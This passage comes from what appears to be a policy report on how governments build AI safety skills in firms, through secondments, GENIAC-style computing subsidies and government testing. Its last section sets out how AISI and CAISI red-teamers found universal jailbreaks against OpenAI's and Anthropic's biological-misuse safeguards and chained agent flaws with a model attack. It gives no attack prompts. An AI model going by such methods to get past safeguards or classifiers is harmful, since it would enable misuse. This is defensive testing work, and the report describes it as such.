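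AI Singapore, which also runs the country's apprenticeship for AI engineers, has its own version of T-Up. For projects between April 2023 and March 2026, it offered to post up to two of its engineers to a locally owned firm for a year, with the same subsidy of up to 70% for smaller firms and 30% for large ones. The firm writes a proposal and interviews the engineers AI Singapore nominates. The engineers then help the firm find and build new AI products, and are supposed to pass on their skills to the employees they work with.

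If the firm that summarises hospital letters were in Singapore, this could suit it very well. A visiting engineer could spend the year assembling letters with known correct summaries, working out which errors matter most and showing the firm's own engineer how to run the tests. The firm would then have a method and an employee who had practised it, which is much more than it could get from a short course.

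But the scheme does not require any of this. AI Singapore expects each project to lead to a new product or process, a new hire, or both, and it wants proposals that could increase revenue. A firm could meet every condition by spending the year on a new feature and leaving the tests as they were. A new hire is the more promising outcome for safety because the firm then has someone who can continue the work. If no one at the firm can follow what the visitor does, it will retain little of the visitor's expertise after the year ends.

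Some people on secondment are much better than others at helping their hosts pick out new ideas, according to research in the *Strategic Management Journal* described by ESMT Berlin, a business school. This depends on how well they understand the new knowledge and how widely they are connected outside the organisation. The research also suggests that permanent staff can learn from them in ways that last after they leave. If the same is true of AI safety, a government would do better to lend one of its few senior testers for three months than a recent graduate for a year, although it would miss the senior tester more.

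### Firms that lend their staff to government

Under its Industry 100 scheme, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes in specialists from industry for between one day a month and one day a week. Their employers keep paying them, "to maintain independence", and all participants need security clearance. By October 2025 the scheme had 160 members, including 43 who had joined during the year. Because they serve part-time, together they do the work of between seven and 32 full-time staff.

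Some members have studied threats to satellite navigation in aircraft, and others have helped the NCSC share intelligence about attacks. The agency has also been recruiting more AI experts. NCSC staff rated over 80% of the members as at least "valuable" to the agency's work, but these ratings do not measure what an energy company learns from lending someone for one day a week. The company presumably expects to learn something, since it pays the whole salary. Part-time service also helps, because the member returns to her colleagues the next day and the firm is never without her for long.

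Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) offers firms something closer to safety training. Its recruitment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), invites companies to lend it staff, normally full-time, as core members of its teams. Highly specialised people can come for two or three days a week instead. The government agency that houses J-AISI pays the company a fixed salary for each person. Full-time secondees spend one day a month back at their company to report on their work and ask what it needs.

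J-AISI's technical team designs evaluations and red-teaming methods, and it is looking for engineers from AI developers. A person who spent a year or two there would practise skills that developers need. The guide says secondees could return to their firms as specialists in AI governance, security or evaluation. It also promises companies early news of developments, as far as confidentiality allows, and priority when they want a speaker for their seminars. These are a recruiter's promises, and the guide has no figures on what staff did after returning.

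J-AISI has few staff in any case. According to the guide, it had 35 in December 2025, 20 of them full-time. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts the total at about 30 in March 2026, compared with around 200 at Britain's AISI. J-AISI struggles to recruit because specialists are scarce and civil service rules limit what it can offer them. Borrowing people from companies is one way around this. The Japanese government has decided to double the staff, but even then J-AISI could send only a few dozen people back to firms every year or two.

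Britain's science department, DSIT, runs a fellowship that brings in experts part-time for 12 months. The 2025 round had 25 places, according to *DSIT opportunities*, a notice from the technology trade body techUK. For the round due to start in autumn 2026, DSIT advertised 33 possible placements, eight of them on AI, including one on frontier AI. DSIT reimburses employers up to what a civil servant at the same level would earn, so a company that lends an engineer who earns more has to cover the difference.

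DSIT tells employers that their staff will come back with new contacts, "regulatory understanding" and a better idea of how to feed into policy. These are useful to a firm, but they mostly help it deal with government. A few placements have been closer to safety work. Asiya Khan, a past fellow from the University of Plymouth, joined what was then the AI Safety Institute and helped develop ways to quantify the harm AI does, but she took that expertise back to a university. The prime minister's office, No10, has a more practical scheme, in which AI engineers spend six to 12 months building systems for government. They can join on secondment from their employer, and those who have had to make a system work in a government department have probably learned something about testing it.

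### What colleagues learn when someone comes back

The best evidence on returning staff comes from American universities. Since 1970, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of non-medical research, has borrowed academics to run its reviews of grant proposals and help decide which to fund. These "rotators" usually stay for one or two years, and in 2016 they made up 28% of the NSF's scientific staff.

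Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein (2019), in *Learning by Seconding*, asked whether a rotator's return helps the colleagues who stayed behind. They studied only colleagues who had won no NSF money in the five years before the rotator left, since these had the most to learn, and matched them with academics of similar standing in similar departments without a returning rotator. Their main comparison covers 431 academics and the NSF money each won in the five years after the rotator came back.

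Academics without a rotator in their department raised about $69,000 on average, and those with one raised an estimated $138,000 more. Most of the increase came in the second and third years after the rotator returned, which makes sense if colleagues first needed advice and then time to write a proposal.

Interviews suggest that rotators passed on their knowledge by telling colleagues which topics the NSF wanted to fund, helping them present their ideas in a way that reviewers would like, and explaining how the process worked. Six of ten colleagues with no previous NSF funding said the rotator had given them valuable help. Five others who already had grants said they had not needed any.

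Kolympiris and colleagues looked for signs that the NSF was simply favouring its former staff's friends, and found none. Academics with an established record of NSF funding gained little, although favouritism should have helped them too. Grants to rotators' colleagues produced as many publications and citations as other grants. Kolympiris and colleagues also found no sign of influence when they compared the old and new colleagues of rotators who moved to a different university after their time at the NSF. These checks make outright favouritism unlikely, though they could miss a subtler kind, such as reviewers feeling warmer towards a department they know.

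A companion study, Hoenen and Kolympiris's *The value of insiders as mentors*, supports the main result. It found that new assistant professors also won more research money than three control groups within two years of a rotator's return.

The academics had often served on NSF review panels before, but their colleagues benefited only after a full secondment, and longer stays had a larger effect. One day a month at the NCSC might therefore teach colleagues rather little. The effect also grew with the academic's earlier service at the university, with each extra year adding about $13,000 to what a colleague raised, perhaps because people ask for advice from someone they already know. It was also stronger for colleagues who worked on similar subjects. An AI firm should therefore send someone who has been there for years and whose colleagues do related work, though a young company may have very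 few such people.

The analogy is limited because nearly all rotators returned to their universities, where many had secure posts. An engineer who has spent a year testing frontier models for a government could choose between several employers, and her old firm would gain nothing if she left. Kolympiris and colleagues also left out most rotators because they could not find full career records for them and their coworkers, so the results come from just 37 departments.

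The bigger difficulty is that the academics became better at getting money from the NSF, which had hosted their colleague. Because the NSF's budget is limited, some of that money must have come at the expense of other applicants. Similarly, if a laboratory's engineer spends a year at a testing institute, her colleagues might learn how to find dangerous behaviour in a model, but they might equally learn how to write the kind of safety report that the institute likes.

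### Conflicts of interest

An engineer on loan from an AI laboratory to a public institute may have to test a model that her own employer built, and she may see confidential test results for rival companies' models. Even if she behaves perfectly, the institute's permanent staff might gradually come to share the companies' view of which risks are serious. Economists call this regulatory capture when a public body ends up serving the industry it oversees, and it can happen without corruption. A small institute that depends on companies for its experts may have few people with a reason to disagree with those companies.

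The schemes deal with these risks in very different ways.

| Scheme | Who bears the cost of the person's pay | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Industry 100 | The employer | Security clearance |
| J-AISI | Government, at a fixed rate | Confidentiality; no bidding for work the person is involved in |
| DSIT Fellowship | Government, up to civil service rates | Background checks |
| NSF rotators | The NSF | No own proposals while there; no handling of recent collaborators' proposals; some limits after leaving |

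The NCSC leaves salaries to employers for the sake of independence, but a secondee whose pay and promotion depend on a company has a strong reason to keep that company happy. This may not matter much for cyber defence, because an energy company and the government both want to keep attackers out. The interests of an AI company and the government differ when the government tests the company's model and might publish an embarrassing result. Paying the secondee from public funds would help a little, though she would still expect to go back to her old manager.

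J-AISI bars a company from bidding on a project only if the company's seconded employee is directly involved in it. This protects those contracts, but the employee could still pass on useful hints about future ones during her monthly day back at the office, so much depends on her duty of confidentiality. The NSF's rules are the most thorough of the four because its rotators help decide who gets money.

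Some conflicts of interest involve an institute's leaders. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) discloses that its executive director, Akiko Murakami, also holds senior posts at the insurance group Sompo. She therefore knows how a big company manages its data, but she is also in charge of writing guidance that Sompo might have to follow. In Britain, the chair of AISI had to declare private interests, including those of close family. DSIT's published register lists investments by the chair's spouse in several companies, which officials had judged to be outside AISI's work.

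DSIT is less strict about openness for its fellows. It publishes their names and employers so that the public can see where its scientific advice comes from, but tells applicants that this is "entirely optional". One of the placements it advertised for 2026 was for an adviser on AI and copyright, which AI developers and publishers are in open conflict over. Readers of the resulting policy would want to know which side the adviser came from. By contrast, UKRI, the national research funder, requires the academics it places in government to declare their interests to their host and follow the civil service code.

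Funding can create a conflict of interest even when a company lends no staff. Horton (2026), in *Government deepens private sector tech push with AI partnerships*, reports that Meta gave $1 million for a group of AI fellows to spend a year building tools inside the British government, including for national security. The Alan Turing Institute, a research body, runs the programme. The fellows Horton names come from research institutions, and the tools will be open-source. These arrangements keep Meta at some distance from the work, but Meta, a large AI developer, still gains goodwill from a government that may need to regulate it.

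Lending public researchers to firms carries less risk of this kind, since the visitor has no power to approve the firm's products. AI Singapore still requires its engineers to have no relation to the firms that apply. A government institute that tests models and lends out its testers would need a stronger rule, such as barring returning testers from evaluating the host firm's products for a year or two.

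Safeguards also limit what a firm can learn. An engineer who returns from a testing institute cannot tell her colleagues which attacks worked on a rival's model, although that might be the quickest way to make their own model safer. She can still teach them how to design an evaluation, how many times to repeat it and how to tell a real failure from a chance result.

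## Can public money build foundation model expertise in firms?

A firm's staff learn much more by training a model themselves than by having a visiting engineer show them how. Few firms can afford the computing power for that, so several governments now help to pay for it. Japan has done so since February 2024 through the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), which has backed 69 projects in four rounds and published an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

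### What firms learn by training a model

A model starts as billions of random numbers, called parameters. Engineers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and software gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. A course can explain this in an afternoon, but most of the work is preparing the data, keeping the machines running and finding out whether the model has improved.

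In January 2025, halfway through GENIAC's second round, the companies met to share their experiences. *GENIAC to Further Support Generative AI Development in Japan* (2025), an event report from Japan's industry ministry, METI, describes their difficulties. Future Corporation, an IT consultancy, had chosen Japanese text and code so full of errors that its model's test scores kept falling during training. Its staff had to inspect the data by hand and write rules to remove the bad parts. They also learned that scores fluctuate during training, so one good result may mean very little.

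Training a large model takes hundreds of processors that constantly exchange results. If one breaks, the whole run can stop, so engineers save copies of the model at intervals and restart from the last good one. They also go back to an earlier copy when the model suddenly gets worse, and must work out whether the data, the settings or the hardware caused it. DataGrid, an image-generation start-up, found that splitting the work among processors made training too slow and had to rework its system. Stockmark wanted to build a model with 100 billion parameters but knew too little about how a model that size would behave, so it first trained one with 15 billion.

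ABEJA, which builds AI for businesses, was adapting Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model occasionally answered in Chinese, even after further training on mostly Japanese text. The engineers suspected either a technique used to adapt the model or Chinese text in Alibaba's training data, and planned a different fix for each. Finding out why a model leaves a drug out of a summary takes much the same kind of investigation.

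The companies gave these accounts themselves, in front of the ministry that was funding them. But companies have little reason to invent difficulties in front of a funder.

### What the practice costs

Engineers estimate the computing that a training run needs with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The table assumes a processor that does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. Both figures are illustrative.

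| Job | Parameters | Tokens | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a small model to a firm's documents | 8 billion | 100 million | 3 | $8 |
| Build a small model from scratch | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 33,000 | $83,000 |
| Build a large model from scratch | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 833,000 | $2.1 million |

Each row covers one run that works first time. Pilot runs and failures can make the total cost several times higher, and the firm also has to pay for data and staff. A start-up with good investors might be able to spend $83,000 on practice, but very few could risk $2.1 million on a first attempt.

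The firm that summarises hospital letters belongs in the top row. It spends so little on processor time that cheaper computing would barely help. It needs a clinician's time to mark the summaries.

### How GENIAC chooses and pays firms

METI pays for GENIAC through NEDO, a public agency that funds new technology. In 2024 slides, the METI official 杉之尾 explained that Japan had willing and capable start-ups, but they struggled to get computing power and data. The government set aside ¥29 billion to speed up AI development, including trials of ways for companies to share data with developers.

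The rules for the fourth round are in NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026). METI scores applications first, and NEDO then scores them with help from outside experts. They judge whether the idea is new, whether the applicant has set a demanding target on a recognised test, and whether its engineers have experience with foundation models and large clusters of processors. Applicants earn extra points for trying the model with a real user, with more if the user is abroad, and for promising their staff a pay rise. Favouring experienced engineers should produce better models, but it steers money away from the firms with the most to learn.

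The scoring table has no item for AI safety. METI and NEDO deal with safety in a separate contest, NEDO's *GENIAC-PRIZE*, which offers ¥800 million in prizes. One strand rewards work on finding and reducing the risks of generative AI, with a first prize of ¥70 million.

In the first round, the government seems to have paid all of smaller firms' computing bills and half of large firms'. In the fourth round, NEDO pays two-thirds of eligible costs for smaller firms and half for large ones, from a budget of about ¥10 billion, or about ¥600 million per project. Projects normally last six months. Eligible costs include computing and data preparation, plus supplies and some travel for smaller firms, but not the wages of a firm's own engineers. Excluding wages should reduce the problem Goolsbee found in American research spending, part of which went into higher pay, although a firm with more processors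 will still want more people to run them.

Winners keep the intellectual property. In return, they have to publish what they learned about development, as far as they can, in blogs or talks, but they needn't release their data, code or models. NEDO also requires them to guard against leaks of important technology. They must limit which employees can see it, try to keep those employees, for example through better pay or promotion, and try to get them to agree not to join a competitor after leaving. Keeping staff gives a firm more reason to train them, but it also slows the spread of skills that the public has helped to pay for.

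The community is meant to spread the lessons anyway. *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (秋元, 2025) lists seminars with engineers from abroad, study groups, events where developers meet possible customers, and an online space for daily discussion. These activities are a sensible response to the externality in research, since a firm that publishes a useful method helps rivals that did not pay for it. Developers also vote for awards at the end of a round, including one for sharing knowledge in the first round. But nobody has measured how much the firms learned from each other.

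### What the winners built

METI (2024) describes the work of the first ten developers. Stockmark built its 100-billion-parameter model from scratch and reported that it hallucinates much less often. Kotoba Technologies made speech models that can do simultaneous interpretation. Turing, a developer of self-driving cars, released a model that handles images and text, along with its data. The National Institute of Informatics was training a 172-billion-parameter model and promised to publish its failures as well as its results.

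The University of Tokyo's project was the most direct attempt to train people. According to NEDO, the university put about 200 of the 700 graduates of its language model course into seven competing teams to build models with 10 billion parameters. The best team then built a larger model, which scored 76 on a set of Japanese comprehension tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The university released the models, code and data.

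GPT-3.5 Turbo was already more than a year old by then. 秋元 highlights a better result, a 100-billion-parameter model built from scratch that beat GPT-4o at Japanese. But 秋元 presented this in November 2025, three months after OpenAI launched GPT-5. Winning such comparisons shows that a firm can train a competent model, but not that many customers will choose it.

Later rounds moved towards specialised models for jobs such as drug discovery, customer support and driving. METI (2026) describes an event in May 2025 where 18 developers met about 120 potential customers and investors. Terasawa, of the IT company ITOCHU Techno-Solutions, said relatively few of the models were ready to use. Consultants from Nomura Research Institute asked for comparisons with advanced foreign models on real business tasks, which would be a much better test than a score chosen by the developer.

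Many first-round winners returned in later rounds. Five of the first ten developers (ABEJA, Kotoba, Preferred Elements, Stockmark and Turing) are among the 19 second-round participants listed by METI (2025). ABEJA and Kotoba won a third time, according to NEDO's list, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*. Sakana AI, also from the first round, returned in the fourth, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*. Its project is one of the 16 in METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026).

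There is a good case for backing the same firm twice, because a team can apply what it learned from its mistakes on a small model to a bigger one. But a firm that needs a subsidy every time still can't train models on its own, and METI hasn't shown which repeat winners are building on what they learned and which remain dependent on subsidies.

Private investment doesn't show whether GENIAC built expertise in firms either. Sakana AI raised about $200 million in September 2024, the month GENIAC's first round ended with its final presentations. But well-known former Google researchers had founded the company, and it had raised $30 million before GENIAC began, so it would probably have found investors without the scheme.

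The government is also funding one group on a much larger scale. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that a consortium led by the technology group SoftBank can receive up to ¥1 trillion over five years, with later payments tied to progress. The first payment is ¥387.3 billion, for a model that controls robots, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). This payment is nearly 40 times the budget for GENIAC's fourth round.

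### What Japan's evaluation found

No official evaluation covers GENIAC alone. In June 2026 a panel reviewed the fund that pays for it, but most of the fund's money goes to other things, particularly semiconductors. METI's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業（AI基盤モデル及び先端半導体関連技術開発事業）中間評価報告書* (2026) gives average scores between 2.4 and 2.8 out of 3. In the category that includes GENIAC, 22 projects had met their targets, 28 were on schedule and seven were late or had missed them.

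This is mostly a check on whether firms did what they promised. Akizawa, a panel member, objected that the short-term goal should be better technology or competitiveness rather than the share of projects that hit their own targets. Another member, Wakabayashi, wanted to judge projects by sales and profits, but METI replied that this information was confidential. METI also keeps the detailed assessments of individual projects secret, so outsiders can't tell which firms became more capable.

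In February 2026, four months before that review came out, a panel met to choose a contractor for a separate NEDO study of how to get the most out of GENIAC, according to NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／生成AI基盤モデル開発のあり方及びGENIACの成果最大化に関する調査」採択審査委員会委員一覧*. A useful study would follow rejected applicants as well as winners. NEDO can already do this, because all applicants agree to let officials and approved researchers use their data to evaluate the policy.

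### How other governments do it

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to compete in building national models with about ₩530 billion of support in computing, data and staff. It planned to judge them roughly every six months and drop the weakest until two remained. In January 2026 it eliminated NC AI for its low score and Naver Cloud for using a component of Alibaba's Qwen, because the contest required teams to do their own training.

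The threat of elimination keeps teams working hard, and the ban on borrowed components forces them to learn every stage of training. But the ban also stops them from reusing a good free component and spending the time on something else, as a sensible business might. Eliminated teams keep their skills, so their share of the money isn't wasted if their members go on building models.

India puts more emphasis on cheap access to processors. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, rents out tens of thousands of them from private suppliers and pays up to 40% of the price for eligible users. It also chooses firms to build national models. The first, Sarvam AI, got 4,096 high-end processors for six months and presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

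The European Union's AI Factories are centres built around public supercomputers, where small firms and start-ups can apply for free processor time and get advice on using it. An earlier EU contest split €1 million and 8 million processor-hours among four companies. The winners had to release their models for at least non-commercial use or publish their findings. One of them, Tilde, a language-technology company in Latvia, released a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages in September 2025.

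Britain's Sovereign AI unit, which has about £500 million, invests in start-ups much as a venture capital fund would, and also buys from them. In August 2026, the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* announced the launch of a procurement scheme that can pay small firms upfront, so that a lack of cash doesn't shut them out. The scheme's budget had grown to £180 million by December, when the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two contracts, worth £5.1 million in total.

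| Scheme | Public money | Who can get it | What they do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIAC, round four | About ¥10 billion | Firms and universities with research sites in Japan | Pay a third to a half; publish lessons |
| South Korea's contest | About ₩530 billion | Five teams, then fewer | Train their own models and release them |
| IndiaAI Mission | About ₹104 billion over five years, for all its work | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies | Usually pay at least 60% of the computing price |
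| EU AI Factories | About €10 billion from 2021 to 2027, including scientific supercomputers | Small firms and start-ups, among others | Report on their results |
| UK procurement scheme | £180 million | British start-ups and smaller firms | Develop and test technology for a public body |

The amounts are not directly comparable, because some pay for machines and others for a few months' use of them.

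These schemes mostly treat safety separately. One of the first four British competitions, with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for technology to test the security of AI agents, but neither of the first two contracts came from it. India's mission has a separate strand for safe and trusted AI. European and Korean developers also have duties under general AI laws. A government that pays for the processors could require every winner to publish a safety evaluation with its model, which would cost very little compared with the training.

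### What research grants do for small firms

The best evidence on whether money like this changes firms comes from grants in other industries. Sabrina Howell's 2017 study, *Financing Innovation*, examined US Department of Energy grants to small firms developing new technology. The department offers a first grant of about $150,000 for early work, and firms that win it can apply for a second of about $1 million.

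Howell compared firms ranked just above the cut-off for a grant with firms just below it, a method economists call regression discontinuity. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading, because officials choose the firms they think are best. Suppose officials rank ten applicants and can fund three. The third and fourth firms are probably about equally good, but only the third gets a grant. The officials didn't know how many grants there would be when they ranked the firms, so they couldn't easily move a favourite above the cut-off. The differences between such firms across hundreds of competitions therefore give a credible estimate of the grants' effect.

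The first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. It also led to more patents and made firms more likely to earn revenue. The effects were strongest for firms that had the most trouble raising money. The much larger second grant did far less. Howell concluded that the early money helped because it paid for a prototype, which showed investors whether the technology worked, and probably not because investors took the award as a sign of quality.

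Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off addresses a weakness in the evaluation of Singapore's T-Up secondments, where economists could match firms on size and sales but not on their plans. Ambitious firms should be about equally common in both groups. However, the results apply best to borderline applicants and less well to standout firms like Sakana AI.

A 2014 study by Raffaello Bronzini and Eleonora Iachini used the same method on research grants in northern Italy. Overall, the grants did not significantly increase investment. Small firms increased their investment by roughly the amount of the grant, but large firms apparently used the money for investments they would have made anyway. This supports GENIAC's lower rate for large companies, and arguably a rate of zero.

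The design of the competition matters too. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell and three colleagues, 2021) studied US Air Force research contracts. In the usual competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, and winning mainly made firms more likely to win further contracts of the same kind. In newer "open" competitions, firms proposed their own ideas, and the winners later attracted more venture capital and filed more patents. GENIAC lets developers propose their own models, which is encouraging. Britain's procurement scheme sets the challenges itself, although winners can sell what they develop to anyone.

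None of these studies measured whether engineers became more skilled, and an energy prototype is very different from a language model, which a competitor may overtake within months. The studies still suggest that modest early grants help most when they go to small firms with little money. The idea that a prototype persuades investors probably applies to language models too, but being selected by the government may matter more in Japan than it did in Howell's study, because the Nomura consultants said GENIAC's selection helped their clients decide which developers to consider.

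METI could run a similar study on GENIAC's applicants, since it has their scores. With only 69 winning projects, few firms would be close to the cut-off, so the estimate would be rough. It would still be the first evidence of what the computing subsidy added.

### Why build models that already exist?

Any company can download a capable open-weight model for free, and many of GENIAC's winners do. Future Corporation started from Meta's Llama 3.1, and a fourth-round winner is adapting Qwen3.5 to understand security-camera footage, according to NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*. As the cost table shows, adapting a model can be thousands of times cheaper than building even a small one, and the firm still learns to prepare data and evaluate results. Governments therefore need another reason to pay firms to build models from scratch.

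One reason to fund domestic models is security of supply. 鶴岡 (2025) notes in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* that Japan's trade deficit in digital services reached ¥6.7 trillion in 2024 and could grow if the country relies entirely on foreign AI. A foreign company can raise its prices or withdraw an online service. It can't take back a model that someone has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones.

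Countries that build their own models still depend partly on foreign technology. In the first round of Japan's GENIAC programme, the subsidy paid for computing from Google and Microsoft. Noetra, the SoftBank consortium's company, plans to use 27,500 processors from the American firm Nvidia, according to *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026). Britain is trying a cheaper way to protect its access to models, without training new ones. One of its first two contracts pays the start-up Doubleword £2 million to run leading open-weight models for the government on British infrastructure.

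Language is a better reason for public funding where foreign developers have little incentive to support the language themselves. Terasawa said in May 2025 that foreign models were still limited in Japanese, even for firms that wanted to adapt them, but each new generation of foreign models may narrow the gap. Japanese also has a large market and a lot of text online, so the case for public money is stronger for smaller languages.

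Subsidies may also favour companies that are already powerful. Wakabayashi complained that reviewers often know little about smaller companies, so selection tends to favour large ones. METI denied this, pointing to the many small and medium-sized firms the fund supports. GENIAC's second-round list supports METI's claim, since it consists largely of start-ups, with a few bigger names such as Ricoh and a Toyota subsidiary. But the SoftBank consortium's grant is so large that it outweighs all of theirs. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions has also won GENIAC support for a separate robot project, according to its *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026). The project includes software that predicts when a robot is about to fail so that a person can step in remotely. This is useful safety work, but a company of SoftBank's size could probably have paid for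 it.

The most convincing reply is that even if a national model is out of date within a year, the people who built it still know how to clean data and rescue a failed training run. They can also understand faults in models they didn't build, though ABEJA's engineers still couldn't inspect Alibaba's training data. Whether this knowledge makes a firm's products safer depends on what the firm asks its engineers to look for.

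If a government mainly wants to build skill, it should spread its spending on computing across many teams. According to the cost table, one large run costs as much as 25 small ones, and 25 teams could each make their own mistakes, as the students in Tokyo did. Some problems appear only at large scale, as Stockmark feared, so a country that wants people who can do a frontier laboratory's work will also need a few large runs.

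## What do developers learn from government testing, tools and guidance?

Between May and August 2025, specialists from Britain's AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. They told OpenAI privately which attacks had worked, its engineers made repairs, and the specialists attacked again. Anthropic went through a similar process with AISI and its American counterpart. Both companies learned from this government testing even though they had built the models and can pay specialists more than AISI does.

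The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST, the US standards agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The AI Security Institute also aims to help developers through testing. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the testing is meant both to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure.

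### What a government can teach a laboratory

Government testers have no stake in a model's launch and get credit for finding faults, whereas a company's own engineers are testing their colleagues' work, often with a launch date approaching. Government testers are only partly independent, though, because the company decides what they may see.

Government testers can also compare models from different companies. A laboratory knows its own unreleased models in depth but can study a rival's only from outside. The AI Security Institute (AISI) works with several developers, so it can see whether a weakness affects one model or many, although confidentiality limits what it can pass on. In one of its public comparisons, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber attacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with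 a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A laboratory can use that figure to estimate how soon attackers will be able to use a free model for help that the laboratory's own model refuses to give.

Governments also employ people who have spent their careers on hacking, intelligence and weapons. In July 2025, a CAISI team with experts in both cyber security and AI agents examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two flaws, which it first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combination worked about half the time.

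OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Its engineers clearly already knew how to repair such flaws, but they learned from CAISI that two apparently harmless flaws became serious when someone combined them with a trick from a different field.

### One round of testing, from access to retest

AI companies rely on both a model's own refusals and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read conversations and flag or block harmful ones. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests. In 2025, AISI's task was to find universal jailbreaks against the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's products to cause biological harm.

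OpenAI began by giving AISI far more access than any customer has. The testers got unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse. They could read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations. OpenAI also turned off account bans and, for some tests, individual safeguards. This helps because, if a product has three layers of protection and the first stops nearly every attack, testers who can't switch off that layer will learn almost nothing about the other two.

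AISI then attacked the system, both by hand and with automated methods. Its team included biosecurity experts and people skilled at attacking AI. They tested single answers and the whole product as a customer would use it. OpenAI says the whole-product tests were especially useful because they exposed faulty settings that let harmful material avoid moderation altogether.

AISI reported its findings privately, since a published jailbreak would help attackers until someone fixed it. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI sometimes built a special version of its system so that AISI could investigate a finding further.

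To make the repairs, OpenAI's engineers changed the product, corrected how they enforced its rules, and gave some classifiers extra training. They also used AISI's universal jailbreaks as a test set to measure how well the monitoring worked. This test set is probably the most lasting thing OpenAI got from AISI, because OpenAI's staff can run the same attacks against every later version.

AISI tested the repaired system and the process started again. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This is reassuring because its testers knew the design and could not be banned, but it applies only to biological misuse and to the attacks that one team thought of that summer.

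Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI a similar range of models, from unprotected to fully protected. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew how close each attempt had come. The teams were in contact every day at critical times.

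Most of the weaknesses led to patches or better detection, but one universal jailbreak prompted Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weaknesses it belonged to. The restructuring is better evidence of learning than a patch, because an engineer can block one attack without understanding why it worked but needs that understanding to redesign the system against similar attacks.

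### Detecting dangerous nuclear questions

Some of the knowledge a safety team needs is secret, so a company can't acquire it just by hiring well. Anthropic, for example, turned to the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to find out whether its model Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list so that people outside government could read it, and Anthropic's engineers turned it into a classifier. The two organizations tested the classifier on hundreds of invented examples, because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores, Anthropic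 refined it, and they repeated the process.

Anthropic reports that in a preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous examples, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all examples correctly. Those figures imply that about 73% of the examples were dangerous, whereas dangerous conversations are very rare in real life. The difference matters because a test with few harmless examples can easily miss a tendency to raise false alarms. If there were 300 examples, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of getting all 80 right.

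If people had 100,000 harmless conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones, the same classifier would raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. A person or another system would have to sort through them.

Anthropic got false alarms once it began running the classifier on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

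Anthropic's staff learned how to build this kind of safeguard and combine it with others. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. But the company still needs the NNSA to tell it whether a new kind of question is dangerous. That dependence will probably last, because no government wants knowledge of weapon design to spread through the AI industry.

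### Tools and guides for everyone else

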